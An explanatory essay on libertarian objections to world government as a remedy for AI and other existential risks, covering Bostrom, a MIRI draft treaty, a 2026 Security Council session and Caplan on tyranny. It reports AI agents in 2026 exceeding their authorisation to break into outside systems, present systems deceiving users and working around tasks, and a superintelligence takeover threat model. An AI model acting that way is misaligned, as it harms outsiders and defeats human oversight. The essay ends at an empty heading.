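# Libertarian objections to global governance of AI and other existential risks

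## What global governance and libertarian objections to it mean

Global governance is the set of rules and bodies through which states coordinate on problems that cross their borders. It ranges from non-binding talks to binding treaties with inspectors. A world government would go further, as a single authority able to make and enforce laws for every state and person. None has ever existed, but advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons have given people new reasons to propose one, because on some accounts any of the three might end civilisation. Libertarians are among the firmest opponents of world government. They put individual liberty and property first and hold that coercion, above all by states, needs strong justification.

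Proposals for a world authority are far older than these technologies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) goes back to Dante, who argued in the early fourteenth century that two equal rulers in conflict need a judge above them both, and that humankind therefore needs one monarch. Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, made the best-known case for a sovereign over individuals and yet saw little reason for a sovereign over states. Without a state, he thought, each person lives in misery; without a world state, each state still shelters the work of its own subjects. That answer depends on how much damage states can do to one another. After the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Albert Einstein called for a world government that would hold all offensive weapons, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney later put the worry in Hobbes's own terms: destructive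 technology has made states as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals were. (Deudney himself rejects a top-down world state and would have states restrain one another instead.)

### The range of institutions

Writers differ on how much force the term "global governance" implies. In *Global Governance*, Benedict (2015) applies it to institutions, norms, formal agreements and informal mechanisms that "regulate action worldwide for the common good". A libertarian would not assume that a given body serves the common good, since that is often in dispute. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, uses the term for something milder, collective regulation "without coercion". Because the term is used so loosely, it is useful to ask what any given proposal could make an unwilling state do.

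A voluntary dialogue cannot compel anyone to act. In July 2026 the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. People Matters' *'Every country has a seat at the table'* reported that the General Assembly resolution behind it created a recurring forum for exchanging experience and developing common approaches. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, put attendance at more than 4,000 people, with representatives from 170 countries. The next session will take place in New York in 2027. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments made capacity-building their top priority in their written submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

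Shared standards have slightly more force. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Adoption is voluntary, but such a standard can become hard to avoid once customers or national laws start to require it.

A treaty creates a legal duty, but without inspectors the parties have to trust one another to comply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provides for verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement. Under it, states without nuclear weapons accept visits from inspectors of the International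 Atomic Energy Agency. A state may still withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

The atomic agency can report a breach but must leave punishment to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that every member state has a duty to apply, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a much purer design for a body with penalties. The princes of Europe would form an irrevocable alliance, with a permanent congress to judge their disputes. If a member broke the treaty or defied a ruling, he could not veto his punishment, and all the others would together make war on him.

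Saint-Pierre's federation already comes close to a government, though it would cover only Europe and rule princes more than persons. In 1946 Einstein proposed a government for the whole world, with a clear constitution, power to settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision, and sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into something similar. According to Richard Falk, a scholar of international law who opposes world government, such a government must at least compel states to submit all disputes to a third party, disarm them completely, make enforceable laws for the world, and have some central leadership. The UN has a sort of central leadership in its Secretary-General and Security Council, but it cannot compel states to submit all their disputes to judgment, and it has not disarmed them.

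An objection to a world government therefore need not apply to an international conference, or even to a treaty with inspectors. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin opposes a world state but praises the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization, which he considers only a very modest limit on sovereignty. He warns that as institutions of global governance become more powerful and centralised, they become more likely to turn into a world state in all but name, and that voters may not notice because no one has called it that. He gives no example of a treaty body that grew in this way. He does note that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, but he uses this to question whether constitutional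 limits on a federal world government would hold. Those federations had national legislatures and taxes to build on, which a treaty body lacks.

### Existential risk and the free-rider problem

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered, but a tyranny that never ended could be one even if it killed nobody. *Singleton*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a single world government would probably reduce most of the large risks, but that a stable world tyranny with modern surveillance would itself be one of them. So a person who cares only about existential risk may still have reason to oppose a world government.

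People who expect separate states to fail to protect themselves from extinction usually argue that this protection is a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as one that each person can enjoy without reducing anyone else's enjoyment, and that nobody can be excluded from. If one country's caution averts an engineered pandemic, every other country escapes it too, including those that took no precautions.

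People are tempted to free ride on goods with these properties, that is, to benefit from others' restraint or effort without contributing. The encyclopedia gives the example of Bob and Sally, who would each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he gets 0 instead of losing 50. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they go without a station they both wanted.

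With dangerous technology, contributing to global safety often means holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes limits on pollution this way, and the same reasoning applies to a government that forgoes a powerful AI system or a line of pathogen research. That government bears the whole burden of its restraint but shares the added safety with the rest of the world, including its rivals.

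Those who go ahead anyway impose what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not agree to bear it. Smoke from a factory, for example, drifts over people who never bought its goods. A laboratory that does risky work with a pathogen keeps the profit or prestige but also endangers people in countries where it has no customers and answers to no voters. Libertarians have a particular reason to take this seriously, because endangering people without their consent may violate their rights.

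How much free riding hampers cooperation depends partly on how many parties must cooperate. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he shirks, but that a thousand people could never manage it. Only a handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, so AI looks more like the two neighbours. Biological engineering, with its many laboratories, is closer to the thousand. The radio-station figures also assume that anyone who contributes alone loses by it, which may be false when there are few contributors and the good is vital. A government that was sure a certain AI system would kill its own citizens would have no motive to build it, even without a treaty. The harder cases arise when governments disagree about the danger, or think it small enough to accept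 for a lead over a rival.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that once technology reaches a certain level, civilisation will very probably be devastated unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now.

### Three kinds of objector

People reject a global authority for largely unrelated reasons. A libertarian like Somin is a cosmopolitan who favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world, and opposes a world state chiefly because nobody could escape it by moving elsewhere. He values the division of the world into states because it allows exit, meaning the ability to leave a jurisdiction for one with different rules, and has no attachment to the states themselves.

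Sovereigntists hold that binding rules should come from a people's own national institutions and not from any body above them. The United States government has taken a similar view of international control over AI. Sovereigntists object to who decides, so they would object even if the global body decided well.

The sceptic thinks the danger is exaggerated. This objection is about facts, and people of any politics can hold it. It is also the objection that events could most easily weaken, because good evidence that an AI system or a new pathogen could destroy civilisation would remove the sceptic's main reason for refusing global governance, but would not affect the other two objections. One person may hold two of these views, or all three.

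Immigration shows how far apart libertarians and sovereigntists are. Suppose a group of states drafts a binding treaty that obliges each of them to admit more migrants and refugees. Somin wants more international agreements that protect the rights of such people, so he has good reason to welcome this one. To a sovereigntist, the treaty takes away one of the most important decisions a nation makes, which is who may join it, and generous terms do not reduce that loss.

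Libertarians and sovereigntists can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, has proposed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational firms, and some 140 governments have endorsed it. Somin opposes the plan because it would stop countries from competing to offer lower taxes. A sovereigntist might oppose it because a nation's own parliament should set its taxes, but would accept a rate of 40 per cent if that parliament chose it. They would differ over AI in the same way, since a libertarian would find much to object to in a strict national licensing law for AI developers, while a sovereigntist would have no objection in principle.

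### The questions that decide the dispute

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on world government divides the objections into claims that it is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. The parties to this debate disagree least about feasibility. Somin agrees that a world government is very unlikely in the near future, but he argues against it anyway because fear of global problems could make it more likely in the coming decades. The remaining disagreement is over three questions.

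The first question is whether a world authority is needed. If agreements among a few major powers can contain the worst technologies, or if the danger is small, there is no case for taking the risk of creating one. Somin thinks such agreements will usually be enough, but he concedes a world government could be the only answer to some grave threat, so his position depends partly on a forecast.

Liberty may also be at risk without global governance. A person can lose every freedom to a neighbour's weapon as well as to a world police force. Without common rules, governments racing one another may watch their own citizens more closely and conscript them, and a company or state may gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

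The last question is whether a lasting tyranny is a greater danger than the catastrophe the authority was meant to prevent. Either could be permanent, so the size of the stakes alone can't answer this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen. A world authority is then worth having only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than it raises the probability of permanent tyranny. *Singleton* applies the same comparison to proposed safeguards such as complete transparency of government. Showing that a transparent world state is safer than a secretive one is easy, but it doesn't show that either is worth having. A safeguard changes the conclusion only if the added risk of tyranny is greater than the reduction in the risk of catastrophe without the safeguard, and smaller than that reduction with it.

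## The case for a global authority over dangerous technology

A world authority would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe substantially to be worth its dangers. The best-known argument that it could is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that governments or scientists have been especially careful.

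### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are so hard to produce that, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had a nuclear weapon. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

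In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories, some of the physicists who lost their jobs would work out what the government was hiding, and scientists in other countries would discover it for themselves. After a few cities had been destroyed, a government might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, using paid informers, police raids on homes, and immediate execution of anyone found with the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that no one can build a bomb.

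The story makes it plausible that the world escaped this fate because of a fact about uranium, with little help from wise policy. It gives no evidence that a technology as bad as easy nukes remains to be discovered, and Bostrom does not claim to have any. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### The semi-anarchic default condition

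The hypothesis predicts devastation, at some level of technology, only for a civilisation that remains in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, and he picks out three features of it:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it almost impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
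2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way of making states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many actors care a good deal about money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He calls the condition only semi-anarchic because anarchy comes in degrees. Well-run states prevent most murders but never all of them, and the rest are tolerable only because one murderer can do limited damage.

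By "devastation" Bostrom means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of the population, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He chose this threshold because he wants to know when people who dislike surveillance or world government could reasonably accept them, and he thinks preventing a nuclear holocaust would be reason enough. The threshold therefore includes disasters from which humanity could recover, whereas it could not recover from a permanent tyranny. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but does not pursue it.

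### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes illustrate what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will carry it out. How easy it must be depends on how much damage a single attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same group could in that time make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, since only one group anywhere would have to succeed. Threats of punishment would not help much, because some people in the apocalyptic residual do not mind being caught.

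A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a few powerful actors, usually states, gain both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived more or less intact. Even a rational government would then have had reason to strike if it feared that the other was about to.

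In a Type-2b vulnerability, the damage comes from many people who each cause a little of it. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three.

The last category, Type-0, covers plain bad luck. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Before the first atomic test in 1945, their colleagues had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom's purer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into "strange matter", an outcome to which physicists give a negligible chance. Type-0 cases differ from the others in that the people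 in charge would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they believe the benefits exceed the risks.

### Why Bostrom thinks both policing and global governance are needed

Bostrom first considers other ways to protect a vulnerable world. One is to stop developing new technology, but a general halt would be close to impossible, and he counts permanent stagnation itself as an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing the most dangerous research while speeding up protective research, a policy he calls differential technological development. For example, it would discourage work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. If the protective technology never comes, this policy only delays the danger.

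Another way to reduce the risk is to change people's motives, but Bostrom expects little from this, partly for arithmetical reasons. Suppose that a new technology might let an ordinary person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and that each is about equally likely. The number of willing killers needed to devastate civilisation then ranges over several factors of ten, while halving the number of such people is a step of only 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent, and in the worst cases one killer would still be enough.

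The remaining option is policing, and Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what a very intensive version might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a human "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places where other sensors replace it. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

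Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if watching one person for a year cost about 140 US dollars. For eight billion people, that comes to about 1.1 trillion dollars a year. He gives no breakdown of the assumed 140 dollars, but he expects falling prices for cameras and computing to make the scheme affordable before long. He suggests that savings on ordinary crime might even pay for it. The greater harm would be to innocent people. Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

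Even if every state policed its own citizens well, states could still attack one another. A government in perfect control of its citizens can launch a first strike as easily as any other, and perhaps more easily, since Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting people. An effective global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and could inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

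The case of the pathogen requires both remedies. If a single malicious release could kill billions, one country that declines to watch its citizens endangers all the others. Bostrom accepts that the country might have respectable reasons for declining, such as a constitutional right to privacy, but he would still call it a delinquent member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. Global governance is therefore needed to make every state adopt the surveillance. A libertarian will find this the hardest step to accept, because it treats a legal protection of liberty as a danger to other countries and leaves no country where anyone could go to escape the surveillance.

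Neither remedy does much about Type-0 vulnerabilities. A world authority that trusted a mistaken calculation would also approve the fatal experiment. Bostrom claims only that the two remedies together would protect against most vulnerabilities, and he adds in a note that world leaders with such powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

### Timing, and the dangers Bostrom admits

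Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance system after a black ball comes into view. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow, leaving hours or days to respond. So he considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He grants that this carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it fully on. Requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates might reduce that risk, but he makes no claim about how likely such a design is to work in practice.

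He is also frank about the wider dangers. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and a majority could use it to stamp out unpopular beliefs and ways of life. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one. Bostrom describes the protection that surveillance and global governance would give as a "considerable reason" in their favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers no judgment on whether it outweighs the reasons against. (The economist Bryan Caplan answers that the proposed cure is itself the thing to fear.)

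The argument also requires less of a world authority than advocates of world government usually want. It supports only the power to prevent the very worst outcomes, not global taxes or a world parliament. Alarmingly, it also does not require that power to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would be enough for his hypothesis.

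In the meantime he recommends narrower measures, mostly in biology. For instance, states could tighten background checks in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. Many people who reject the Panopticon could accept these measures.

### How world governance might reduce the risk of extinction

Global governance might make the world safer even if no technology would destroy civilisation by default, because states that fear one another do dangerous things with less destructive technologies. Jebari and Adler (2025) make this case in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper for Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies. They are concerned with how long a high risk of extinction can last. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this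 century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, the chance of disaster within a thousand years would be 84 per cent. Jebari and Adler therefore think humanity needs a lasting change in its circumstances, and that a "world system of governance" would be one.

Jebari and Adler expect a global authority to help in three ways. It would make war between great powers less likely, and they argue that only such a war would use enough weapons to threaten extinction. It would also reduce the rivalry that leads governments to cut corners in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, built a programme able to produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. They expect rivalry over AI to have similar effects. Finally, it would help states cooperate instead of hoarding and concealing, as many did with protective equipment and data during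 the COVID-19 pandemic.

The philosopher David Thorstad had argued that a world government would change less than this. A government cares about its own citizens, and Americans make up about a twentieth of humanity, so a world government would have perhaps twenty times the American government's incentive to prevent extinction. To people who believe the risk is very high, a twentyfold increase would not be very reassuring. Jebari and Adler reply that the gain would come from removing the rivalry between governments, whatever any single government cared about.

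The reply is good, but the paper establishes less than its conclusion suggests. Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance partly as one that significantly reduces the risk of war between states, so much of the benefit follows from the definition. They say that the size of the reduction is difficult to predict. Their definition covers everything from a voluntary union like the European Union to a world state with a monopoly on force, and they treat these as much the same for avoiding extinction. If they are right, that is a reason to choose the looser union, which puts less power in one place. And because they count only extinction, they do not count a permanent world tyranny as a loss.

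### Why one AI developer could endanger everyone

Bostrom mentions AI only briefly, as a possible Type-2a vulnerability, but for others it is the main reason to want a global authority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in full. It is a proposal from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence.

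An automated training process shapes the behaviour of a modern AI system by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can look at those numbers and say with confidence what the system will do in a new situation, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. If such a system became far more capable than people and its goals did not include their survival, it might disempower or kill them, either to prevent them from building a rival or as a side effect of something else. Whereas an accident at a chemical works harms those who live nearby, carelessness by one company building a superintelligence would put everybody at risk, including people whose own governments had banned the technology.

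The weak point is the claim that developers will fail to control such a system, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge they do not fully defend. They cite expert opinion and the failures of present systems, which deceive users and find ways around the tasks their developers set. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but the argument does not need a majority. Even a chance of killing everyone considerably smaller than one in ten would far exceed the risk that regulators allow a nuclear power station.

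Competition makes restraint harder. Suppose the leading developer thinks its own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and believes that a less careful rival's system has a 20 per cent chance. If the leader waits, the rival will go ahead. Launching first then seems responsible because it halves the danger, even though the danger would be far smaller if both waited. The rival may well reason the same way about the leader. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but everyone else continued, they would gain perhaps a couple of years.

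In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, exceeded their authorisation and harmed outsiders. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* also reported that an OpenAI agent had gained access in June to an Australian government portal holding health-care statistics. These incidents make the argument less hypothetical, because developers lost control of their systems and some of the harm fell on people in another country. They do not show that anyone could lose control of a system able to destroy civilisation, and Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported that Hugging Face defended itself with the help of a Chinese AI model.

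### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose a draft treaty whose parties would promise not to develop superintelligence by any means, and not to allow anyone within their borders to do so. Because nobody can tell in advance how capable a new system will be, the draft regulates the amount of computation used to train it, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetical operations.

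| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The main ban is strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed its limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the frontier, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using those models, and the treaty body could exempt safe applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

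The parties would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen such chips at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the prohibited level. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the main ban only very slowly.

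The United States and China would do most of the supervising. Inspectors from both countries would be on site for any training run in the middle band, to check that the developer's code used only techniques from an approved list. Either country could refuse permission for a run. The two countries would also be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, each with a veto over the decisions of its technical body. Other states could join the Council later, but the draft does not entitle them to a seat.

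The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could build it without crossing the threshold for monitoring. Eventually home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues would rather stop the research than have anyone monitor those. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find out whether those people were doing it. Whether states could enforce such limits without mass surveillance is disputed.

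If a state refused to join, the parties would deny it AI chips and the machines for making them. If it still tried to build superintelligence, they would go on to sanctions and visa bans, and if those failed, they could "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work by other means. A party that cheated could face similar treatment, and chips would be gathered into a few known places partly so that other states could disable them. Under the draft, the parties would also presume guilt to some extent, treating any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for.

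The treaty falls short of creating a world government, since it has no world legislature or police force and each state would enforce the rules on its own territory. But it would bind countries that never agreed to it, under the direction of two powers that most of the world's people cannot vote out. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous to liberty, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem of control and governments had dealt with dangers such as the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency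 and confidence-building measures.

### What the laboratory heads asked of the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, presented part of this argument to the UN Security Council, though they asked for something much milder. The headline of Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* said they wanted the UN to enforce safeguards, but the requests it reported did not go that far. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Of these, verification would intrude most on national sovereignty, and arms control treaties already provide for it.

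Altman was less specific. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quoted him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted governments that are accountable to their people to shape those decisions and cooperate internationally. He also warned against letting any one person, company or country use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, which is a reason to be cautious about a global authority as well as a monopoly.

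Amodei and Altman differed in emphasis on whether companies could hold back without help from governments. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but he also told the Council that "no company and no nation can manage this alone", Mint reported. Altman said that companies had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said the race was "not a law of nature" but the result of choices that the companies had made. If he is right, the companies could end the race by choosing differently, which somewhat weakens the argument from competition. Bengio still urged governments to set up binding international frameworks.

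Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected restricting AI development through new structures of global governance, telling the Council that rapid progress did not justify it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation and cooperation across borders. RMF24 reported that the session ended without an international agreement or any common limit on the pace of development.

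## The objection that a world government could become a permanent tyranny

Bostrom and the drafters of the superintelligence treaty both concede that governments could abuse the powers they propose. National governments also abuse their powers, but most of the cruellest have fallen or mellowed within a few decades. *The Totalitarian Threat* (Caplan 2008) argues that this happened largely because freer countries existed alongside them. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and might lead to stable totalitarianism, in which the regime lasts for centuries or longer because nothing inside or outside it can end it.

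Caplan uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature and have an official ideology, a single ruling party, police terror and central command of the economy. He cites death tolls of 20 million civilians for the Soviet Union, 25 million for Nazi Germany and 65 million for Maoist China. He distinguishes these regimes from authoritarian governments, which are far more common and have often lasted a long time.

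### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Caplan's clearest case is Nazi Germany, which lasted less than thirteen years and ended only through military defeat. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks he would have remained dictator for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted.

Stalin and Mao were less expansionist and ruled until they died. The danger to their systems came with the choice of a successor. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, kept the structure of the Soviet state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. He also let the Party admit that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised believers at home and abroad. The colleagues who later removed him suppressed discussion of the Party's "mistakes" but did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, they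 had trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead them, and in 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms escalated, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, followed by the Soviet Union in 1991.

China changed faster. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping reduced ideology's role in daily life, effectively privatised farming and moved gradually towards a market economy. The Communist Party kept its monopoly on power, so Caplan describes this as a change from totalitarian to authoritarian rule.

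Caplan argues that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to the old policies, even though they could have continued them. He rejects the explanation many people in the West would give, that the systems changed because they did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks more ruthless predecessors could have prevented the reforms. The Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, could have considered only hardliners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

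Caplan argues that the successors lost faith mainly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Censors could hide much of this from the public, but senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves.

That explanation fits Gorbachev and Deng better than Khrushchev, who publicly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. He and his colleagues had another reason to end the terror. Stalin had killed so many senior communists that none of them could feel safe while his methods continued. Officials under a world tyrant would have the same reason, even without a richer country to envy. Caplan himself warns that there are very few cases to learn from, and the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that he thinks they basically count as one case.

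### Why a world state would be harder to end

If a totalitarian government keeps its country open to foreign influence, its rulers' successors will lose faith in the system. It could protect its officials from that influence by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian governments are bad at innovation and need to borrow ideas from abroad. A closed country therefore stagnates, and its neighbours eventually become strong enough to remove its rulers at little risk to themselves.

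A world government would escape the dilemma because its officials would have no better-run country to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that might weaken us". He thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be nearly as stable. The main danger to rulers in such a world would be secession, since any new country might turn liberal and make the rest look bad.

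North Korea is an awkward case for this theory because it shows that a closed tyranny can survive for generations beside a much richer and freer neighbour. The state dates from 1948, its rulers have twice passed power from father to son, and their nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous. If neighbours are such an unreliable check on tyranny, a world government would make less difference to a tyranny's lifespan than Caplan suggests. It is more certain that a global tyranny would make more people suffer, since North Korea rules only a small part of humanity and some of its people have escaped.

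Caplan's mechanism also implies that surveillance of ordinary citizens would not make a tyranny permanent. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who could end the system were secret sceptics inside the Party, and cameras in private homes would do little to find them. Caplan worries more about brain scans that might one day reveal what an official really believes, and genetic tests that might let a party exclude people inclined to think critically. Drugs that prolonged life could almost entirely remove the problem of succession. Caplan says Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in peak condition.

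On this view, Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would be most dangerous in its effect on officials, who would wear the same recording tags as everybody else. The tags could not detect private doubts, but they could make it very hard for two doubters in the leadership to find each other. Caplan acknowledges that technology has also worked against totalitarian governments, since photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise. He proposes a typically libertarian remedy, which is to leave individuals free to use the new biological technologies and watch closely what governments do with them.

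### Whether a democratic world government could prevent a worse one

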